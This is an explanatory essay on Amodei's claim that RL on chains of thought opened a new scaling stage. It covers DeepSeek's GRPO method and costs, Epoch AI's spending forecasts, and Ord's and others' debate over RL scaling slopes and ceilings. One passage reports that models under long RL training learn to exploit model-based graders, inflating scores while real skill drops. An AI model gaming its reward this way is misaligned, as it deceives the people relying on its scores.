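# Dario Amodei's claim that reinforcement learning on chains of thought opened a new stage of AI scaling

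## What Amodei argued in January 2025

A large language model is trained in stages. In the first and traditionally largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The calculation used in training is called compute, and researchers measure it in operations, chip-hours or dollars.

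Developers then refine the base model, for example with reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Developers make a model polite and helpful by using scores that reflect human preferences. On verifiable tasks, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass tests, a computer can do the scoring. Training on verifiable tasks can teach a model to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A model that has learned to do this at length is called a reasoning model.

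DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave a base model a question and had it write 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward. A second rule rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning and its answer in their proper places, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. What steered the training was how each attempt compared with the other 15:

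A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 attempts. Suppose four attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve are wrong and get 0. The right attempts then have a value of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, and the adjustment makes the model more likely to write text like the right ones. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

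DeepSeek's researchers ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each on an experimental model, R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, though the scoring did not reward length itself.

### The occasion

OpenAI had used this method first, in o1, which it announced in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 averaged 74% on AIME, against 12% for OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o. A graph in the announcement showed accuracy rising with the compute used for RL, which is the relationship Amodei's claim is about. A second graph showed inference scaling, in which the same model becomes more accurate when it uses more compute to answer by writing a longer chain of thought.

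DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3's base model, in January 2025. R1 scored about as well as o1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the training of V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576M at a rental price of $2 an hour. This excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, but the figure was often repeated without that caveat. On 27 January technology shares fell sharply. Shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell 17%, and the company lost roughly $600 billion of market value, Fortune (2025) reported.

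Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, responded within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He called Nvidia's fall baffling and argued that DeepSeek's releases did not weaken the case for export controls, the US rules that restrict which advanced AI chips companies may sell to China. Amodei spends most of the essay building up to that conclusion by describing three "dynamics" of AI development and using them to interpret V3 and R1.

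### The three dynamics

Amodei began with scaling laws. Other things equal, training with more compute gives smoothly better results on a wide range of tasks. He illustrated this with round numbers, in which a $1M model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10M model 40% and a $100M model 60%. The relation between compute and performance is called a scaling curve, and this one is log-linear because each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. Going from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9M, and going from 40% to 60% costs an extra $90M.

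Amodei calls the next dynamic "shifting the curve". Companies keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, and he calls each of these a compute multiplier. With a 2x multiplier, the 40% model costs $5M and the 60% model $50M. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and occasionally about 10x. He guessed that the combined effect had reached about 4x a year.

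He argued that companies do not shrink their budgets as a result, because a better model is worth so much. A company with $100M and a new 2x multiplier spends the full $100M on a model that would have cost $200M, rather than saving $50M. On his illustrative curve, that model would solve about 66% of the tasks.

The 4x figure is a rough estimate. Amodei started from 1.68x a year, which he took from a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI. That rate matches the main result of *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the compute needed to equal AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Amodei made his own estimate in extending the rate from image recognition to language models and raising it to 4x, and he seems to have included hardware gains that the older figure leaves out. Epoch AI, in *The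 least understood driver of AI progress*, later gave a best guess of 10x a year for better algorithms and data, with a range from 2x to 50x. By contrast, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, argues that the 4x probably counts some progress twice, for instance engineering work that only keeps a larger cluster of chips as busy as the smaller one was. The dispute mostly affects Amodei's verdict on V3, which relies on the 4x figure, and not his claim about RL, which doesn't rely on it.

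The last dynamic is "shifting the paradigm", in which companies occasionally add a new type of scaling to the training process. Amodei wrote that companies mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023. In 2024, RL on chains of thought became a new focus, as a second stage applied to an ordinary pretrained model. Because this stage was new, every company was still spending little on it: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He called this period a "crossover point", when a powerful new kind of training is still cheap enough for several companies to do well.

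### A cheaper curve and a new quantity to scale

Compute multipliers and new paradigms are easy to confuse, since both give more performance for the money. If C is the compute a company spends on pretraining and f(C) is the performance it gets, a multiplier m turns f(C) into f(mC). The company stays on the same curve but needs less compute to reach a given performance. A new paradigm turns f(C) into g(C, R), where R is the compute spent on RL. The company now has two budgets to set, and R has its own curve, with its own starting point, slope and possibly a ceiling.

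The difference matters for competition. A multiplier that every company adopts doesn't change their ranking. On Amodei's illustrative curve, a company with ten times the budget of another stays 20 points ahead. But spending on a new quantity starts near zero for every company, so one that had spent $6M on pretraining and one that had spent $100M could both afford to go from $0.1M to $1M on RL. If the curve is log-linear, the next gains of the same size cost another $9M, then $90M, then $900M, so most latecomers could keep up at first but not later. Amodei did not spell out this arithmetic, but his talk of being "early on the scaling curve" depends on it.

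The first reasoning models were not enough to show whether RL was a new quantity or just one very large multiplier. Epoch AI treated the advance as a multiplier in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimating that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10x the pretraining compute to match o1 on a few maths and science tests, with a wide margin of error. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that about half of such a gain came from the training and half from longer thinking at the time of use. A one-time gain of 10x would belong with Amodei's rare large multipliers. The stronger claim, that RL is a new quantity, requires performance to keep rising as R grows through many tenfold steps. OpenAI's training graph was evidence for this in January 2025, but it covered a single maths exam.

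### The verdict on V3 and R1

Amodei thought the public had focused on the wrong model. V3 was "the real innovation", he wrote, and should have caught people's attention a month earlier. He credited DeepSeek with real engineering advances in the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that a model keeps while it processes text, and in "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text (in V3, 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters).

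Even so, he judged that V3 was no cheaper than expected from the trend. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". With costs falling 4x a year, a model of equal quality should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. V3 was somewhat weaker, and he put the gap at about 2x on the scaling curve, so its expected cost was about an eighth of Sonnet's. Eight times V3's $5.6M is about $45M, so V3 was at or behind the trend unless Sonnet cost more than that.

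Amodei found R1 "much less interesting" than V3. It added the RL stage to V3 and essentially replicated o1, and it was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it showed users its chain of thought, while o1 showed only the final answer.

Amodei described V3 as a pure pretrained model, apart from the small amount of RL that was usual at the time. But DeepSeek's researchers report that they also used distillation, training V3 on the outputs of an early R1-type model to pass on its reasoning ability. Part of V3's strength in maths and code therefore came from the new paradigm, so comparing V3 with the pretraining trend makes it look slightly better than its pretraining alone would justify. This doesn't affect Amodei's account of R1, which started from V3's base model, before the distillation.

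In his low assessment of R1, Amodei also overlooks what DeepSeek made public. OpenAI had not documented its method in technical detail, as Lawfare noted, so outsiders had to guess at it. DeepSeek published its method, including the finding from R1-Zero that RL could work without human-written examples of reasoning. The software developer Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, pointed out that Amodei never mentioned that anyone could download DeepSeek's models. When the interviewer Jordan Schneider raised this on ChinaTalk soon afterwards, Amodei replied that the strength of a model mattered far more than whether its maker had released it. That may be right about commercial rivalry, but by his own argument a company needs only a strong base model to benefit from cheap RL, and from December 2024 any company could download one.

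### The five premises

Amodei did not number his steps. Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. RL on chains of thought is a new quantity to scale, alongside pretraining.
2. In early 2025 every company was spending little on it.
3. Small sums therefore bought large gains, and several companies could make good reasoning models, provided they started from a strong base model.
4. Spending on RL would rise to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, and the gains would continue.
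5. The period of easy catch-up would then end, and access to chips would decide who leads.

Amodei supported these claims unevenly. He knew what Anthropic was spending on RL but was presumably estimating its rivals' spending. He reported that companies were working "very quickly" to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He assumed the gains would continue at that scale, and the essay contains no data on this.

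The fifth premise depends heavily on that assumption. If RL stopped producing gains, the leaders would stall and slower companies would eventually reach the same level with fewer chips. Distillation could also keep the cost of catching up low, since a company that trains on a leader's outputs avoids much of the expense of discovery. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs an existing stronger model, but that it can speed the spread of advanced abilities. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. His case for stricter export controls starts from the fifth premise, which he stated outright in the ChinaTalk interview when he said that DeepSeek's place near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get.

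Amodei did not tie the figures in "$1M instead of $0.1M" to R1, o1 or any other named model. Epoch AI, in *How far can reasoning models scale*, could not tell whether he was estimating costs for particular models or giving a general hypothetical. The figures show how steep he thought the early part of the curve was, but they don't establish what any model cost.

He also said the gains were limited to "select, objectively measurable tasks", such as maths and coding competitions, and to reasoning that resembles them. OpenAI had found a similar pattern when it tested o1-preview, the early version of o1 it released in September 2024. Human judges preferred it to GPT-4o by a wide margin for coding, data analysis and maths, but they did not prefer it for some ordinary writing tasks.

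## How cheap the first reasoning training was, and how fast spending grew

The best evidence of what companies were spending on RL when Amodei wrote his essay came later from DeepSeek, which published enough about R1-Zero and R1 for outsiders to estimate what the training cost. OpenAI published nothing comparable for o1.

### DeepSeek's bill

DeepSeek's method of comparing each attempt with the others on the same question has a name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO uses the group's average instead of that prediction, which makes training simpler and cheaper. For each attempt, the procedure adjusts the model so as to increase

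min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D

A_i is the value of attempt i relative to its group, by the formula given earlier. ρ_i is the adjusted model's probability of writing that attempt, divided by the probability for the model that wrote it. The "clip" keeps ρ_i within a range, so making a right attempt more than 1 + ε times as likely in one round brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and β (0.001 here) sets the penalty for drifting.

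Scoring by fixed rules also kept the cost down. The researchers did not use a second model to grade the reasoning tasks, because a model in long training learns to exploit its grader, and retraining the grader takes more compute. When they used such a grader to make R1 more helpful, its scores kept rising while R1 got worse at programming contests. They therefore used such graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

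R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. DeepSeek ran them on 512 Nvidia H800 chips in 198 hours, a little over eight days. At $2 per chip-hour, each attempt cost about 4 cents. This run produced all of R1-Zero's improvement on AIME.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from V3's base model to make R1. The researchers first trained it on a few thousand readable examples, which they had made by cleaning up R1-Zero's output, and then ran RL. They had the resulting model write about 600,000 correct chains of thought, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, retrained the base model on all of them and ran RL once more. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the costs as follows:

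| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, 19 times as many as DeepSeek's entire reasoning training. That reasoning training cost between the $0.1M and $1M in Amodei's illustration.

### Why an earlier estimate was three times higher

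Before DeepSeek released these figures, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1M. Erdil multiplied the number of steps by the attempts per step, the average length of an attempt and the operations needed for each token (a word or piece of a word). The first version of DeepSeek's paper did not state how many questions each step used or how many attempts were made at each question. Erdil took both numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, and called this the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. The real numbers were 32 questions with 16 attempts each, so each step had 128 times fewer attempts than Erdil assumed.

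An error that large would have made the estimate about a hundred times too high, but another error offset most of it. Erdil assumed that the chips would run at about 23% of their maximum speed during RL, as they had during pretraining. If attempts averaged 4,000 tokens, as Erdil thought, R1-Zero needed only about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so 512 chips running for 198 hours must have averaged about 1% of their maximum speed. Longer attempts would raise that figure, but probably only to a few per cent. Erdil had considered 5% unrealistically low. The speed is so low because in RL the chips spend most of their time generating text one token at a time, which uses their capacity poorly. Denain and Wu (2026) assume lower chip efficiency for RL than for pretraining for the same reason in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

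RL's share of training therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured in operations or chip-hours. By this estimate, R1-Zero's RL took roughly 0.2% as many operations as V3's pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 3.75% in chip-hours. Chip-hours are the better measure for Amodei's argument because companies pay for chips even when they are idle.

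### How many companies could follow

By May 2025, eight months after OpenAI announced o1, several other companies had released reasoning models. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba (QwQ-32B-Preview), xAI (Grok 3 Reasoning), Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), Nvidia (Llama-Nemotron Ultra) and Microsoft (Phi-4-reasoning). This fits Amodei's premise that several companies could make good reasoning models during the crossover period.

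Epoch AI calculated how much compute RL took for two of these models. Nvidia used 140,000 chip-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, almost the same as DeepSeek's total for R1. This was less than 1% of the compute Meta had used to pretrain the original base model. Microsoft's RL stage had 90 steps, each with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems, and used less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute.

But before RL, both companies trained their models on chains of thought from stronger models. Nvidia used R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. Their low costs are good evidence that catching up was cheap, but little evidence of what RL costs a company that has no stronger model to learn from. R1-Zero is better evidence of that cost, because DeepSeek applied RL to V3's base model without first training it on examples of reasoning.

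Some readers of Amodei's essay objected that it never mentioned R1-Zero, which they considered a more important result than R1. Amodei may have thought it old news, if Anthropic and OpenAI already knew that RL worked without human-written examples of reasoning, but neither company had published this. The result strengthens Amodei's case on cost, because a company that can skip those examples doesn't have to pay to collect them and needs only a base model, questions with checkable answers and some chip time.

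A more common objection is that $294,000 covers only the final runs. It excludes trial runs on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, any failed runs, and the researchers' pay. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to final training runs. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over periods that ran into 2025. If DeepSeek's RL work followed the same pattern, its full compute cost would have been between $1.3M and $3M. The real cost could have been higher, because these ratios cover all of a company's models and a new method may need more experiments than an established one. Amodei also distinguished the cost of a final run from a company's total spending when he discussed the $6M figure for V3. He valued the chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned at about $1B, and even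 $10M for R1 would be small by comparison.

The missing cost of the base model matters more. Erdil thought most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a base model as good as V3, because a better base model answers more questions correctly at the start and so learns more from each one. Amodei's premise allows for this, but the $294,000 covered only adding reasoning to V3, whose final training run alone had cost $5.6M. Other companies could download V3 instead of training their own base model.

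### What happens when a small share grows tenfold

RL started as such a small part of the budget that companies could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to get about 100 times as much pretraining compute as post-training compute, which means the compute for all the later stages, RL included. Suppose that RL starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, and that pretraining stays the same:

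| RL cost (pretraining = 1) | Total cost | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 82% |
| 10 | 11.00 | 450% |

For a model with $200M of pretraining, Epoch's illustrative figure for GPT-4.5, and $2M of RL, a tenfold increase in RL spending raises the total from $202M to $220M. A second tenfold increase raises it to $400M, and a third to $2.2B. If each increase improves performance by about the same amount, the first gain costs $18M and the third costs $1.8B, which would make it one of the most expensive projects in the industry. DeepSeek had less room to increase RL spending, because its RL for R1-Zero and R1 already came to about 5% of V3's chip-hours. Two tenfold increases would have raised its total to more than six times the cost of V3.

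This arithmetic underlies Amodei's crossover point, and sceptics of RL scaling accept it too. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord attributes the first year's impressive gains to the "very low base" from which RL started, and argues that further increases of that size will soon be impractical.

In May 2025 Epoch AI used similar reasoning to forecast when the rapid growth would end. RL compute appeared to be growing tenfold every three to five months, while total training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At tenfold every four months, RL compute grows 1,000-fold in a year, so its ratio to total training compute rises 250-fold. It would close a 100-fold gap in about ten months and a 1,000-fold gap in about fifteen. Epoch concluded that RL would probably catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026, and that its growth would then slow to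 the overall rate. The forecast used the $1M estimate for R1 as one of its starting points. Replacing it with the actual $294,000 would delay the date by a little under three months.

### From o1 to the models of 2026

Epoch based its growth rate on a single pair of models, o1 and o3. When OpenAI presented o3, it showed a graph in which the final version had ten times the training compute of o1, and Epoch put four months between the two releases. The presenters did not explain what the axis measured. Epoch inferred that it was RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph scored around 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would hardly be possible if the axis showed total training compute. OpenAI left the amounts off its o1 graph, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out, so outsiders know the ratio between the models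 but not how much compute either one used.

Labs probably kept their spending on RL modest for a few more months. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described this spending as generally small, especially compared with pretraining.

xAI then made a much larger commitment. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI reported running RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 chips, and a chart from the launch showed RL compute close to the level of pretraining. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported xAI's statement that this was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. xAI also said that it had made its training six times more compute-efficient, which in Amodei's terms is a 6x compute multiplier on top of the extra spending.

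Converting this to dollars takes some guesswork. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500M. If half of that went on RL, xAI spent about $250M on it, which would confirm Amodei's prediction of "hundreds of millions" within six months. xAI's launch slides showed the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, so under the same assumption Grok 3's RL would have cost about $25M, a tenth as much as its pretraining. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, only weeks after Amodei wrote that RL spending was small for everyone. $25M was still a small share of the total, but it was far more than the $1M in his example.

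OpenAI also shifted its effort towards RL, though outsiders don't know by how much. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL alone. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI didn't have time to run the experiments and prepare the suitable training data it needed to expand post-training to GPT-4.5's scale. Its projected spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5B in 2024 to about $9B in 2025.

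DeepSeek increased its spending more slowly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The researchers used RL to train separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and searching for information. They then trained a single model on the specialists' outputs and gave it thousands more steps of RL. If the 10% refers to V3's original pretraining, the budget was at least 266,000 chip-hours, or a little over $500,000. That minimum is less than twice what R1 cost. The actual budget may be well above it, and it includes post-training other than RL.

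*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes the comparison harder. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train specialist models, but it replaced the final RL stage with a form of distillation that trains the main model on the specialists' evaluations of its own attempts. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the larger V4 model also took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, so RL compute would have roughly tripled even if its share had stayed the same.

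The highest published share for 2026 comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL, more than five times what went into the base model. The figure doesn't separate RL from Cursor's other additional training, and Cursor benefited from starting with a model that Moonshot had paid to train. Consistent with the arithmetic above, Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute.

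Epoch's forecast has held up where outsiders can check it. xAI's RL training reached the scale of pretraining in mid-2025, somewhat earlier than predicted, and Cursor's had passed it by 2026, though DeepSeek's was probably still well below it at the end of 2025. In September 2025 Epoch AI repeated that RL could not keep growing at the early rate for much more than another year. Outsiders can't tell whether growth has since slowed to about fourfold a year, because they would need a series of RL budgets from the same company, and OpenAI and xAI disclosed ratios without amounts. Epoch had also suggested that progress in reasoning models might slow down along with the spending. It later reported the opposite in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

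Amodei's prediction of "billions" is not as well supported. The largest RL budget that can be inferred from these disclosures is Grok 4's, at a few hundred million dollars.

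## Whether more reinforcement learning keeps paying off

OpenAI's o1 graph covered a single maths exam. Amodei made a much broader claim in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Patel that Anthropic was getting log-linear gains on many kinds of RL task. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," he said in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Anthropic has not published these curves, so outsiders can't tell which tasks they cover, how many tenfold increases in training they span or how steep they are. Two curves can both be log-linear while one requires far more training for the same improvement. Amodei's statement describes the curves' shape but not their slope, which is the subject of the most detailed argument against RL scaling.

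### Ord's argument about slopes

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord started from the two graphs in OpenAI's o1 announcement. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute, on a logarithmic axis that covers a hundredfold range. Accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% on the inference graph, but only from about 33% to 66% on the RL graph, so a tenfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL takes 10,000 times the compute, compared with 100 times through inference.

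Ord then checked this against o3. In OpenAI's launch graph, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%, close to what the rule predicts. With ten times o1's RL compute, o3 also needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's results, as the two slopes imply. GPT-5 had a similar reduction in tokens relative to o3. Ord took this as a sign that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but OpenAI has not disclosed the amount, so that comparison can't test the rule.

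Ord compared RL with pretraining using the jumps between successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one from a study of board games, suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, one GPT-sized jump would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Ord thinks RL is this inefficient because the model may generate thousands of tokens to get a single score, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

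Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold from its tiny base without more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, that would mean five new data centres for every chip in the existing one. Ord expected one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 to be affordable, and in a November version of the essay he allowed for a hundredfold one. After that he saw "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Further gains would have to come mostly from longer chains of thought, which companies pay for with every answer.

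The 10,000x figure is better supported than the 1,000,000x figure, which combines rough ratios from quite different tasks and is very sensitive to them. If a tenfold increase in RL compute helped two thirds as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, instead of half as much, the 1,000,000x figure would fall to about 32,000x.

An exam score is also an awkward measure of progress because it can't go above 100%. At the slope Ord measured, a model at 88% would reach that ceiling with less than ten times more compute, even if it could still learn much more. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with small game-playing networks they trained at Google DeepMind, whose average game score was hard to extrapolate. When they instead ranked the networks against each other with Elo ratings, as in chess, performance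 was log-linear and they could predict it for runs with up to 100 times more compute.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data were too limited for strong conclusions, because Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points on graphs with unlabelled compute axes. His November version partly addresses the problem with the axes by reproducing a later copy of the graphs, on which OpenAI printed the relative amounts of compute, but the objection about the number of points still applies.

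Epoch's more important objection was that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. While RL was still cheap, OpenAI had little reason to economise on it. Epoch pointed to ScaleRL, a training method from late 2025 whose curve was more than twice as steep as that of DeepSeek's GRPO. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show what the leading companies have achieved. But doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000x to 100x, and his 1,000,000x to 1,000x. Even 1,000x would be very expensive for a company whose RL already costs as much as its pretraining.

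Epoch also disputed how long longer answers would stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, Epoch calculated that the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. It estimated that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models behind some of these savings. Falling prices also don't answer Ord's main point, because they make last year's abilities cheaper without making the next tenfold step of RL more productive. Epoch agreed with him that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs well.

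### Ceilings, and what moves them

ScaleRL came out of the largest published study of RL scaling. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing ways of training. Their longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as R1-Zero, though on newer and faster chips. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and regularly measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

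P(R) = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (R_mid / R)^B)

R is the RL compute spent so far, P(R) is the accuracy at that point, and P₀ is the accuracy at the start. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. R_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that midpoint. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, and it predicted the second half closely.

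| RL compute (midpoint = 1) | Share of total gain, B = 1 | Share of total gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.99% |

With B = 1, the tenfold increase in compute up to the midpoint yields 41% of the total gain, the next tenfold increase yields another 41%, and the one after that yields 8%. A researcher who had seen only the first two increases would extrapolate in a straight line and expect the third to yield 41% as well. In one set of comparisons, ScaleRL's exponent B was about 2, which means nearly the whole gain comes from two tenfold increases.

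This makes OpenAI's graphs surprising, because accuracy on AIME kept climbing over four tenfold increases in compute. Perhaps the curve for a leading model is much shallower, or perhaps OpenAI improved its methods and training problems between o1 and o3 and so moved to a higher curve before the old one flattened.

Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. An earlier version of their method levelled off at 52% until they used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, while ScaleRL's ceiling was 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

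The ceiling therefore applies to a particular model, method and set of problems, not to RL as a whole. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same problem can be too hard for one base model, useful to another and too easy for a third. A company that builds a stronger base model can train it on problems that were useless before. If the company also keeps adding new kinds of task, the model's average performance could keep rising after the curve for each task has flattened. But stronger base models, longer attempts and new tasks all cost money, and no public study shows how long a company can keep this up.

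### Straight lines and S-curves in 2026

A straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until the curve bends. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that both fitted the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model almost perfectly. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. When they trained on maths alone, the model stayed closer to the straight line, but when they added programming problems, it levelled off below the straight line's forecast. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for maths.

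Log-linear results such as Amodei's are therefore to be expected whether or not performance will eventually reach a ceiling. The same is true of the graph in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), one of the few such graphs a large company has published. It shows log-linear gains on the training problems and smooth gains on problems the model had not seen. Meta plotted training steps instead of compute, and a step takes more compute when the model writes longer attempts, so the graph doesn't show how much compute each gain required.

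Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how the two kinds of training interact. They did this with chess, because they could train many small models from scratch and check every move. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Before the curve flattened, performance followed this rule:

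P = f(L) + s(N, T) · (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ R_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next move in games it hasn't seen. N is the size of the model, T is the amount of pretraining data, and R_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The first term means that a model with a lower loss performs better after the same amount of RL compute. In the second term, s is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grew with the amount of pretraining data. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths.

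This weakens Ord's extrapolation, because o1, o3 and GPT-5 reportedly share one base model. The slope he measured may hold only for RL on that base, and RL on a better-pretrained one could have a steeper slope. The best share of compute for RL also rose as total compute grew, from 5% to 32% for the smallest chess model the researchers examined in detail. If large language models behave the same way, a company gets the most from RL by scaling pretraining too, which fits Amodei's description of RL as a second stage added to the first.

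### New abilities or more reliable ones

Some researchers doubt that RL teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2025 study led from Tsinghua University, Yue, Chen and colleagues gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model widened that range.

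If this held in general, the base model would limit what RL could achieve, and scaling RL would be much less independent of the base model than Amodei suggested. RL could still improve models a lot within that limit. In the same study, the RL-trained models' accuracy on a first attempt was more than 40 points below what the base model achieved in 256 attempts.

The distinction is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. The base model could already do the task in principle, but it succeeded too rarely to be useful.

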